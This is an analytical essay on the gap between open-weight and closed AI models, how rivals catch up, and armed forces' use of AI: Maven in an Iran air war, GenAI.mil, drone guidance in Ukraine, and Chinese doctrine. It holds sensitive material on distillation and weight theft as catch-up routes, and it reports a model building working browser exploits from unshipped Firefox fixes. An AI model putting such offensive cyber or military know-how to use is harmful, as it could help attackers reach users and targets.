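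The length of a lead depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Release-day figures therefore make followers look closer than they usually are, and they show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. In June 2026 Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December, the day of Raschka's measurement. The average gap over 18 measures, however, had stayed flat at just under five months.

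Other general measures agree fairly well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's measurements, puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) uses a different measure. It cites the shrinking gap between the best American and Chinese models on a public ranking, from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent, as a sign that American leadership has weakened. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* had already put the gap at two per cent in 2025, so nearly all of the narrowing had happened by then.

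The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity tests. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), as Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

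The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result from its own tests in the summer of 2026, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Models attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, and tried to attack simulated networks from start to finish. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it. One simulated network takes 32 steps to break into, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about twenty hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that network as a model almost seven months older. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months in 2025, so followers seem to have been catching up in this field.

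A lead in months is a poor measure of how much better the leading model is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Open-weight models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can. If the closed model manages twelve-hour tasks, the open-weight one manages tasks of about seven hours. That difference could matter a great deal to a force that wants AI to plan an operation without help, but hardly at all to one that wants summaries of intelligence reports.

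### What public tests miss

Public tests probably make followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that open-weight models were four to six months behind on nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on eight tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, and the test's questions can also end up in the training data. The analysis also finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's result, although AISI tested only cybersecurity.

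The gap may be wider on long tasks. Results from AISI's simulated networks suggest this, but AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and they have no active defenders. In Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind. Military work often combines long tasks with images, so planners who rely on a general index may underestimate the lead that matters to them.

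Unreleased models are the largest unknown. Raschka counts from the date the public can use a closed model, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, only to selected defenders, so a measure based on public releases would leave it out. A government that can use a company's internal models may therefore be further ahead than the published figures suggest. Followers may also be further along than they appear, since a Chinese developer can use its own model before releasing the weights. Nobody outside the companies can say which delay is longer.

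Cost also affects the lead, because a state that gets a capability late usually pays less for it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or thirteen-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. Costs fall fastest just after a score is first reached, by 66 per cent a quarter. At that rate, a follower six months behind pays about a ninth of the original price.

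However, armed forces buy finished work rather than test scores. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models generate enough extra text as they reason to cancel out the lower price per word. Even Zhu's quality-adjusted price index only about halved each year, and excluding tests whose questions may have leaked into training changed that rate considerably. Old capabilities do become cheap, but a force that always wants the newest model may save nothing.

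### How rivals catch up

The simplest way to catch up is to download a model. In November 2024, Reuters reported from a review of Chinese research papers that researchers, some of them from the Chinese armed forces' Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. They adapted the model with about 100,000 records of military dialogue and intended it to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company could do little to enforce them on a copy that someone else was running.

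A paper about ChatBIT is not evidence that any unit used it, and Meta dismissed the model as outdated. The researchers published in June 2024, when their version of Llama was at least about a year old. They had taken longer to turn a free American model into a prototype than a Chinese company now takes to match the best closed American model.

Published methods also help followers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek matched it 130 days later and published its own method, so others did not have to rediscover it.

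Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer does not need the teacher's weights, only its answers to a large number of questions. Elbaum considers distillation a major reason why the gap has narrowed, and cites a 2023 Stanford project that spent about $600 teaching a small model to follow instructions by copying the answers of an OpenAI model. That sum excludes the cost of training the model Stanford started from, Llama, which Elbaum puts at $82,000 for Meta. Distillation makes the last part of the work cheap for a developer that already has a decent model. Outsiders cannot begin distilling a model until they have access to it, so a company that keeps its best model to itself delays its imitators.

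Theft of the weights would be the quickest way of all. Unlike the stolen designs for stealth fighters, they would be a finished product.

### What keeps the leader ahead

Computing power is harder to copy than a model. Developers need it to train larger models and try out more ideas, and armed forces need it to run many copies of a model at once. Of the AI computing power delivered since 2022, 72 per cent went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022 to preserve this lead, but trade data cited by Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia.

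Elbaum argues that distillation makes chip controls insufficient, because a student model needs much less computing power than its teacher did. The small size of some followers supports this. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, although investors have since given it far more to spend. But the leaders have stayed ahead, and it is hard to know how close the followers would be if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

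User feedback may become another source of advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could train their models directly on it. Developers whose models people download and run on their own machines see much less of this feedback. If such training turns out to matter, the companies with the most users would have data that imitators cannot get by querying those companies' models.

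### From a lead to catch-up time

The catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped, can be longer than the research lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has a simple model of it. The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion from the leader, through copying of every kind, closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If G is the gap in capability and the leader has halted, then

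dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

It reaches zero after

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u compares the follower's gains from diffusion with its gains from its own research at the moment the leader halts.

With u = 3.92, δ = 0.133 and an initial gap of 100 points, the follower at first gains 13.3 points a month from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that combined rate of 16.7 points a month, it would close the gap in six months, the length of the research lead. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to copy. After six months the follower is still 31 points behind and gains only about four points a month from diffusion. It needs another six months to close the rest, since the total time is T = ln(4.92)/0.133, or about 12 months.

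The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These two figures determine u and δ, and they imply that about 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. With the same catch-up time, the share would be 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share, and a follower that relied only on its own research would close a six-month lead in six months rather than 12.

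Gan's full model also lets the follower's research speed up as its computing power grows and better AI helps with the work. Gan again sets the lead at six months and the catch-up time at 12, and δ is now 0.106.

Real leaders have not halted. If the leader in the simple model keeps advancing at 16.7 points a month, the gap stays at 100 points. The follower can overtake only if the leader slows to less than the 3.4 points a month that the follower achieves by itself. Copying can therefore keep a country close behind the leader but cannot put it in front. This would explain why open-weight models have stayed a few months behind for more than two years. There are other possible explanations, such as rapidly growing investment on both sides, and the pattern would break if the leader's advances began to speed up its own research.

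Gan also compares two ways of lengthening the catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security, lengthens it from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, lengthens it to 13.5. The two cuts differ in size, and Gan does not estimate how hard either would be. When the catch-up time is twice the lead, small cuts of equal proportion lengthen it by about the same amount.

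### How long a pause could hold

Catch-up time also limits how long two countries could agree to stop developing stronger models. Suppose both halt, and the follower then secretly starts again. The leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it. If the follower restarts at the beginning of the pause, the leader has 12 months. But both countries keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After a year of pause the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, although the visible gap between their models has not changed.

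The less time there is to respond, the more the countries must spend on monitoring to make cheating unattractive. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, neither side would sign. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could, from the start, catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would hold at the main example's monitoring costs. By this reasoning, chip controls that keep the rival's computing power low also make a pause easier to sustain.

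Gan chose the costs and the values that each country attaches to control, and acknowledges having no evidence to guide some of those choices. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the dates. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is worth having in itself. In Gan's calculation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause gets ahead for a time, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first. The follower gains from cheating only if it can use its better model while it is ahead.

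### When integration takes longer than the lead

Integration time is the time a force needs between getting access to a capability and using it well in operations. In a hypothetical example, State A gets a powerful model at month 0 but needs 30 months to integrate it, because its data are scattered and its approvals are slow. State B gets an equally good model at month 6 and needs only 18 months. B is ready at month 24 and A at month 30, so A is six months behind in operations despite its six-month research lead. A follower is ready first whenever its integration time is shorter than the leader's by more than the head start.

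A follower does not have to be exceptionally well organised to cancel out a research lead of three to ten months. If integration takes two forces about two years each, the follower only has to be somewhat quicker at it.

Much of the work of integration carries over from one model to the next, although the example assumes that a force has to repeat it each time. Once a force has connected its data, retrained its staff and settled who may approve what, it can replace the old model with a new one. Suppose both states have finished this work, each then needs a month to change models, and the next model reaches A at month 36 and B at month 42.

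| | A gets it | A can use it | B gets it | B can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Month 0 | Month 30 | Month 6 | Month 24 |
| Later model | Month 36 | Month 37 | Month 42 | Month 43 |

A is now ahead by six months, and it stays ahead with every later model as long as its developers keep their lead. The research lead counts in full again because both sides now take the same short time to integrate a model. B's better organisation gave it an advantage for six months, between months 24 and 30. That advantage could decide a war fought in those months, but B cannot expect to keep it.

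The addition of Claude to Maven, which was already years old, suggests that a military can replace the model in a system it already uses. A model that drafts reports can easily replace another that does the same, but one that can run a whole supply operation by itself raises new questions about who is in charge. Each time AI becomes able to do a different kind of work, forces may have to repeat part of the integration, which gives the better organised force another chance to gain an advantage.

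This affects Elbaum's proposal that the Pentagon should get new models before the public does. A head start of a few months is worth little to a force that needs two years to put a model into use, and a lot to one that needs a month. Elbaum seems to recognise this, because the proposal also includes a process for quickly adapting each model to military work.

A short research lead can be valuable when a model is useful almost immediately, as in cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a paper from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced that model, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was also good at building complete attacks, though it scores somewhat lower than Mythos Preview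 on Epoch AI's index.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix reaches people's computers. Epoch AI took fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and gave them to GLM-5.3. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model used them to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

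## What have armed forces gained from the AI they already use?

By the end of 2026, AI had helped direct more than five weeks of American air strikes on Iran and had guided drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The United States had also given commercial chatbots to more than half of its defence staff, and China was preparing to use AI in a future war. Officials and companies have published many figures on these efforts, but most measure activity, such as strikes, users or drones built, and few show whether AI made a force fight better.

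### Maven in the air war against Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines data and intelligence from many separate systems so that military staff can find targets and plan strikes in one place. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the system to pick out the most important targets and help choose the weapons to use against them.

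The war began on 28 February 2026, and in the first 24 hours American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. The strikes hit Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and a school in Minab.

The tenfold figure is the closest to a measured gain in targeting, but it is not a comparison of the same force with and without Maven. The first day of a planned war is also unusual, because staffs can prepare the opening targets long in advance. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The total of 13,000 over 38 days averages about 340 a day.

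That is far below the 5,000 targets a day that Maven could reportedly process once it included Claude. The two figures measure different things, since analysts may process a target and decide not to attack it. But if the 5,000 figure is even roughly right, finding targets did not limit the campaign. The limit was more likely the time people needed to approve strikes, or the supply of aircraft and munitions, which a better model could have done little to increase.

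Maven's contribution was hard to judge at first. In the spring the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance, and Al-Monitor assumed from the speed of the strikes that it had played a central role. By May, officials were saying more. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with supporting strikes across the whole campaign, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that defence users got through 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words that a language model reads or writes) a day. That figure measures how much people used the software, which doesn't show what they gained. Seck (2026) reports a more useful kind of claim from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command. He said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign. The Air Force could in principle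 check this by comparing losses among aircraft with and without the tool.

None of this won the war. Steckler found no strategic success in the strikes and compares them with the bombing of Vietnam, where hundreds of thousands of attack sorties were a notoriously poor measure of progress. In November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Khamenei's son now led Iran and that the country was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders confused this with the separate question of whether more strikes bring victory.

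The outcome of the Iran war is weak evidence that Maven failed. Former officials said that the AI systems largely worked, and perhaps no amount of bombing would have achieved the war's aims. Fast decisions helped Germany in 1940 because ground troops used them to cut off the Allied armies. An air campaign can destroy far more in a day than before and still leave the enemy's government in place. The war is therefore evidence against the idea that faster targeting is enough to win, although a slower campaign might have gone worse.

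### Nearly nine years from project to war

Maven took almost nine years to reach that first day. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to develop software that recognises objects in images. Google worked on it until 2018, when thousands of employees protested and the company decided not to renew its contract. The Maven Smart System grew out of this project.

At the start of 2026, most of the armed forces still did not have the Maven Smart System. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy head of research and engineering, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September. In March, with the war already under way, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make Maven a formal long-term programme by the end of the fiscal year. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available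 service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands only in October.

Not all of those years were spent on integration, since engineers also had to build the software, and image recognition itself improved a great deal. Even so, a research lead of a few months looks small by comparison.

Some of the gain seems to have come from reorganising. Stanley said that units rebuild the process around the software, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Supply is much less integrated. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said the department was very good at tactical uses but not at connecting its data to logistics, procurement and suppliers. He asked whether its supply chains could sustain a campaign like the one against Iran for months or years,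 and he is now working on what a war of 90, 120 or 180 days would require.

### GenAI.mil and the counting of users

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. It is intended mostly for office work. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an Army contracting officer in Texas who uses AI to help with contracts. Early users had mixed reactions, but all the main services have since made it their preferred system, according to an April 2026 DefenseScoop article.

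The number of users has grown very quickly, though officials seem to count them in different ways. They reported 1.2 million in April and 1.5 million in June. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the platform, and that about half a million of those used it nearly every day. That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. The number of people who used the platform in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it, so one of the figures must be out of date or count something else, such as accounts. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, had described the 1.5 million in June as daily users, three times Mazol's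 later figure for near-daily use.

Even an accurate count of prompts would be weak evidence of military effect. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office reports that 1.6 million people generated "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. If the total was 90 million, the average was 56 prompts per person, or about two a week. Many users had joined only recently, and heavy users must account for much of the total, so the typical user probably wrote fewer.

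The same office says that the platform has cut many tasks from months to days. This may well have saved a lot of staff time, but that improves a fighting force only if the time is used for work that matters in a fight, such as repairing aircraft or training crews. The Pentagon could test this by giving the platform to some maintenance units before others and comparing how many of their vehicles are fit for use. Without such a comparison, the military figures don't rule out the result found in surveys of civilian firms, where most firms used AI but nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity.

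So far, the department has mostly adopted GenAI.mil without integrating it into how its offices work. That could change, because staff have built hundreds of thousands of AI agents on it, and Stanley says the department is now working out how to fit agents into that work.

Computing power could limit the armed forces' use of AI before organisation does. Stanley said the spread of AI into everything scares him, mainly because of capacity. The department also cannot train a model on secret data in a commercial data centre, so Mazol wants Congress to fund secure, government-owned ones. The United States has received most of the AI computing power delivered since 2022, but its armed forces can presumably use only a small part of it for secret work.

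### Drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, by Steckler's account, and both it and Russia build millions of unmanned machines a year. Most are small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. Few can do much without a pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which it probably would not have done if software could replace them.

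AI helps drone pilots most at the end of the flight. Both sides jam radio signals, so a pilot often loses control of the drone just before it arrives. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) explains how software called pixel-lock can steer the drone without a radio link. While the drone is still outside the range of the jammers, the pilot hands control to the software, which locks onto the target in the video. For each new frame, the software scores how likely each small patch of the image is to contain the target and steers towards the best match, until the drone hits something.

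AI-assisted drone navigation has produced one of the few measured gains from military AI. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS study, which found that it raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. One Ukrainian company supplies a guidance module for $300. If a drone costs $500 and 15 per cent get through, each arrival costs about $3,300. With the module, the drone costs $800, but if 75 per cent get through, each arrival costs about $1,070. The strikes were still not very precise, so not every drone that arrives destroys a vehicle.

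The invention behind this gain, pixel-lock, was already in expensive weapons in the 1970s. In Ukraine, companies began putting it on cheap drones in large numbers. Grossman and Goldman conclude that a force needs a good-enough model built on data its people understand, and a way to get it into an operational system, but not the newest model. In their experience, such projects fail because the data are poor, the model never leaves the laboratory, or operators have too little training. Drones fit this conclusion well, but following an object across a video picture is a small, fixed task, so success at it is weak evidence of what a force would need to plan a campaign.

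These gains may not last. Some units now control their drones through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and requires no AI. Both sides also fool cameras with inflatable weapons, fake bunkers, smoke and cloaks that hide heat. According to the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, Russian engineers can detect a new radar emission or heat signature and field a countermeasure within weeks.

Ukraine keeps up largely because it changed how it approves, funds and updates equipment. Before 2022, testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years, and now it can take as little as two weeks. Fundraising campaigns pay for equipment within days, and a programme called Brave1 moves civilian technology to the front. Software developers work close to the units and send them updates during the fighting. One soldier told Steckler that the risk of new equipment failing was not a concern, because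 units just stop using whatever goes wrong. That approach is practical for cheap drones but not for fighter aircraft.

Nobody has separated the effect of AI from that of skilled pilots, cheap manufacturing and desperation. One analyst attributes at least 80 per cent of a drone mission's success to the pilot, and soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Russia also learns quickly from the front, so fast feedback seems to have kept each side from falling far behind without giving either a lasting lead.

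### Is the American gap institutional?

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) argues that the United States is behind in military AI because of how it buys weapons, not because of its technology. The article compares three approaches. Western countries set detailed requirements early, then test and certify the result, which typically takes five to ten years. Russia sends weapons to the front early and improves them based on how they perform there. Ruzic believes China combines advanced technology with fast deployment. He treats Ukraine separately, as an emergency system that no country could run in peacetime.

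The main example is the Lancet, a Russian drone that carries a warhead and crashes into its target. It costs $30,000 to $35,000 and often destroys equipment worth millions. Its makers work under sanctions and use smuggled parts, including American Nvidia processors. Ruzic argues that such limits push a force towards weapons that are cheap, easy to change and good enough. Trackers using public sources had counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. Russia claims a hit rate of 77.7 per cent, but such counts probably leave out many failures.

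The comparison of speeds is weaker because it sets the time the West needs for a new weapon against the time Russia needs to modify one it already makes. The article also gives the cycle as "weeks" in one place and six to eighteen months in another. American forces can be quick as well. In summer 2025 a small company called SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that engineers had copied from Iran's Shahed. Less than a year later, American forces were flying it in combat in the war with Iran. Military technology can evidently also spread from a weaker state to a much stronger one.

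Evidence from Ukraine and the Pentagon also supports Ruzic. Ukraine's approval times fell from years to weeks after it changed its rules, so the old procedures must have caused much of the delay. Officials told Steckler that Replicator, the Pentagon's programme to field thousands of cheap drones, had to use the services' existing contracts and that a committee from the services picked the aircraft. Most of the drones it delivered were Switchblades, which had struggled in Ukraine and cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones there cost less than $1,000. Ruzic nevertheless cites Replicator as a model of the speed the Pentagon should aim for.

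Better institutions would not solve the whole problem, however. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States costs a hundred times as much, because American weapons cannot legally contain most Chinese parts. American workers also earn roughly ten times as much as Ukrainian ones. Chinese drones make up 90 per cent of the American commercial market, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. Ruzic could call the restriction on Chinese parts institutional, since it is a government rule, but dropping it would make American drones depend on parts from China, which the United States might have to fight.

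SkyFall, a Ukrainian company working with a British partner, won the first phase of an American competition for drone contracts worth more than $1 billion. It scored 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up, on criteria that included ease of use and speed of production. American companies competed on the same tasks, so slow purchasing by the Pentagon cannot be the whole reason they did worse. SkyFall's experience of the war and its access to cheap production probably helped. Institutional problems therefore seem to slow how fast the American armed forces choose and update their equipment, while the limits on how much they can build seem largely industrial.

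Ruzic also wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by "cost per effect", the total cost of a programme divided by its confirmed results. In the article's example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, ten times as much as a $30,000 weapon that destroys one. The example assumes that every cheap weapon hits, and it ignores the value of the Reaper's surveillance. If only half the cheap weapons hit, they would cost $60,000 per target, which is still much less. A bigger problem is deciding what counts as an effect, because counting targets struck would have made the air campaign against Iran look like a great success.

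### China without a recent war

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so the evidence on its military AI comes from what its forces buy, write and rehearse. Purchase notices and research papers, like the one on the ChatBIT model, can show which uses interest Chinese forces, but not whether a unit received the software, trained with it or trusts it.

Ruzic acknowledges that he inferred the Chinese approach from outside signs, because Chinese institutions are closed to foreign observers. One sign is military-civil fusion, the policy of moving commercial technology into the armed forces through permanent channels. The state also sets AI standards for civilian and military users together, and its support for the industry does not depend on a crisis. China has also tested some equipment in exercises. In March 2026, a swarm of unmanned L30 boats practised patrolling and intercepting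 other vessels off the southern city of Zhuhai. An earlier exercise, Joint Sword-2024B, rehearsed a blockade of Taiwan with ships, aircraft, the coast guard and rocket forces.

These exercises are evidence that the boats can work together and that China can coordinate large forces on a day it chooses, but they are poor evidence of how either would perform against an enemy. The British army's tank exercises in the 1920s were useful because the tanks could lose, but foreigners cannot easily tell how freely the opposing force may resist in a Chinese exercise.

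Ruzic's own reasoning should also lead to more doubt about China. The article mainly argues that combat reveals faults that controlled tests miss, and that this is why Russia and Ukraine improve quickly. China has had no such combat, yet Ruzic expects it to match the West in technology and Russia in speed. China can learn something from other people's wars. Its manufacturers, who supply parts for both Russian and Ukrainian drones, probably know what a large drone force needs, but its military officers do not have that knowledge. China's clearest strength is its industry, which has over 80 per cent of the world's drone market and would matter more the longer a war lasted.

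Ruzic's account of doctrine relies mainly on two articles by Wang Ronghui, published in May 2023 and September 2025 in PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper. Wang describes "dissipative warfare", which aims to spread disorder through an enemy's military, political and economic systems in a continuous cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and evaluating. In Ruzic's reading, China would exploit the delays that Western forces accept so that people can review machine recommendations. The Iran campaign casts doubt on this idea, because the United States kept its commanders responsible for the use of force and still struck more than 1,000 targets in a day. Newspaper articles also do not fully establish doctrine, since they do not show what officers learn or how units train.

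The Chinese armed forces study the systems they might face. Their news site, 中国军网, has covered the American Maven system in *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "US military uses Maven system to drive intelligent transformation"). Steckler adds that China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", teaching them to corrupt an enemy's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms and attack its data infrastructure. A force without combat experience might do relatively well at this, because it can prepare against a system that its rival already uses in public. A force that depends heavily on one system for targeting also has more to lose if such an attack works.

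### Eight barriers, and what a major war would remove

Steckler sorts the obstacles to AI in the American armed forces into eight groups, drawing on experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, defence companies and universities. Steckler uses autonomous drones as the test case, then considers what would happen to each obstacle if the United States fought an all-out war against an equal such as China.

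| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that fit on small devices do about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Cultural inertia | In 2016 a general opposed buying more drones because it would take money from piloted aircraft | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
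| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for the munition | Much faster procedures |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing surveillance drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Some motor components have only two or three suppliers in the world | Output would rise, but the worst shortages would remain |
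| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout unmanned helicopter first flew a year after its contract, then needed six more years for clearance | Faster tests, with some minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship's captain delayed an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat | Still very complex, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq and up to an hour in Afghanistan | Faster approval, but commanders would still decide |

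A war would most quickly remove the barriers that are mostly a matter of getting permission. The United States set up its War Production Board within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor and gave it sweeping powers over industry. Shortages of parts would take longer to fix. Ukraine has tried for years to build drones without Chinese components and, despite the pressure of war, still cannot do so completely.

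Integration is also slow under pressure, even with equipment that other forces have used for decades. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have F-16 fighters, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and in that time it lost aircraft in crashes linked to pilot error. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan took years to develop a new doctrine for fighting insurgents, and hundreds of people died because of delays in supplying vehicles that could survive mines.

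Interviews and a case study can show that these barriers exist, but not how many months each one adds or which matters most. People who have tried to change an organisation may also remember that it resisted more clearly than they remember why. Steckler partly guards against this by arguing that some barriers, such as testing and human control over the use of force, should stay. In one of the examples, which has nothing to do with AI, the Army began to develop a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025, so at least some of the delay in military AI must come from the organisation.

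The problem is probably less severe for software than for drones, which Steckler counts among the hardest cases. A program like Maven needs no motors, batteries or launch catapults. Maven's users doubled between January and September 2026, and the war with Iran spurred much of that growth even though it was far from an all-out war. But users are easier to add than new doctrine or supply lines, which the Pentagon had still not connected to Maven by September.

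For this reason, Steckler thinks that what the American armed forces have already tested, trained on and integrated when a war starts will matter far more than what they can improvise. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, but it still rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to the enemy. Ukraine did build most of its drone force after the Russian invasion of 2022, but it could do so only because it survived the first months of the war, largely with older weapons.

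## Could a research lead decide before rivals can respond?

The American armed forces took almost nine years to get from the first Maven project to the opening day of the war with Iran. If other AI capabilities take even a third as long to put into use, a research lead of three to ten months can rarely decide much. This comparison assumes that leads stay short and that new capabilities stay hard to use. People who expect invention to matter most doubt both assumptions. AI that speeds up AI research might turn a lead of months into a gap so wide that even a badly organised leader wins. Some capabilities, such as breaking into computers or reading encrypted messages, may also work almost as soon as a state has them.

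### A lead that feeds itself

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* essays describe how a lead could grow by itself. Once AI can do an AI researcher's job, a company can run a huge number of copies around the clock, and he thinks they could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. During that year, a rival six months behind would lack progress that used to take five years. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a similar feedback loop, but they expect rivals to sabotage an AI project rather than let it get that far.

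AI already speeds up AI research to some degree. The closest outside study of this effect is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewing data on staff, computing power and unreleased models. The team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much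 of the reasoning.

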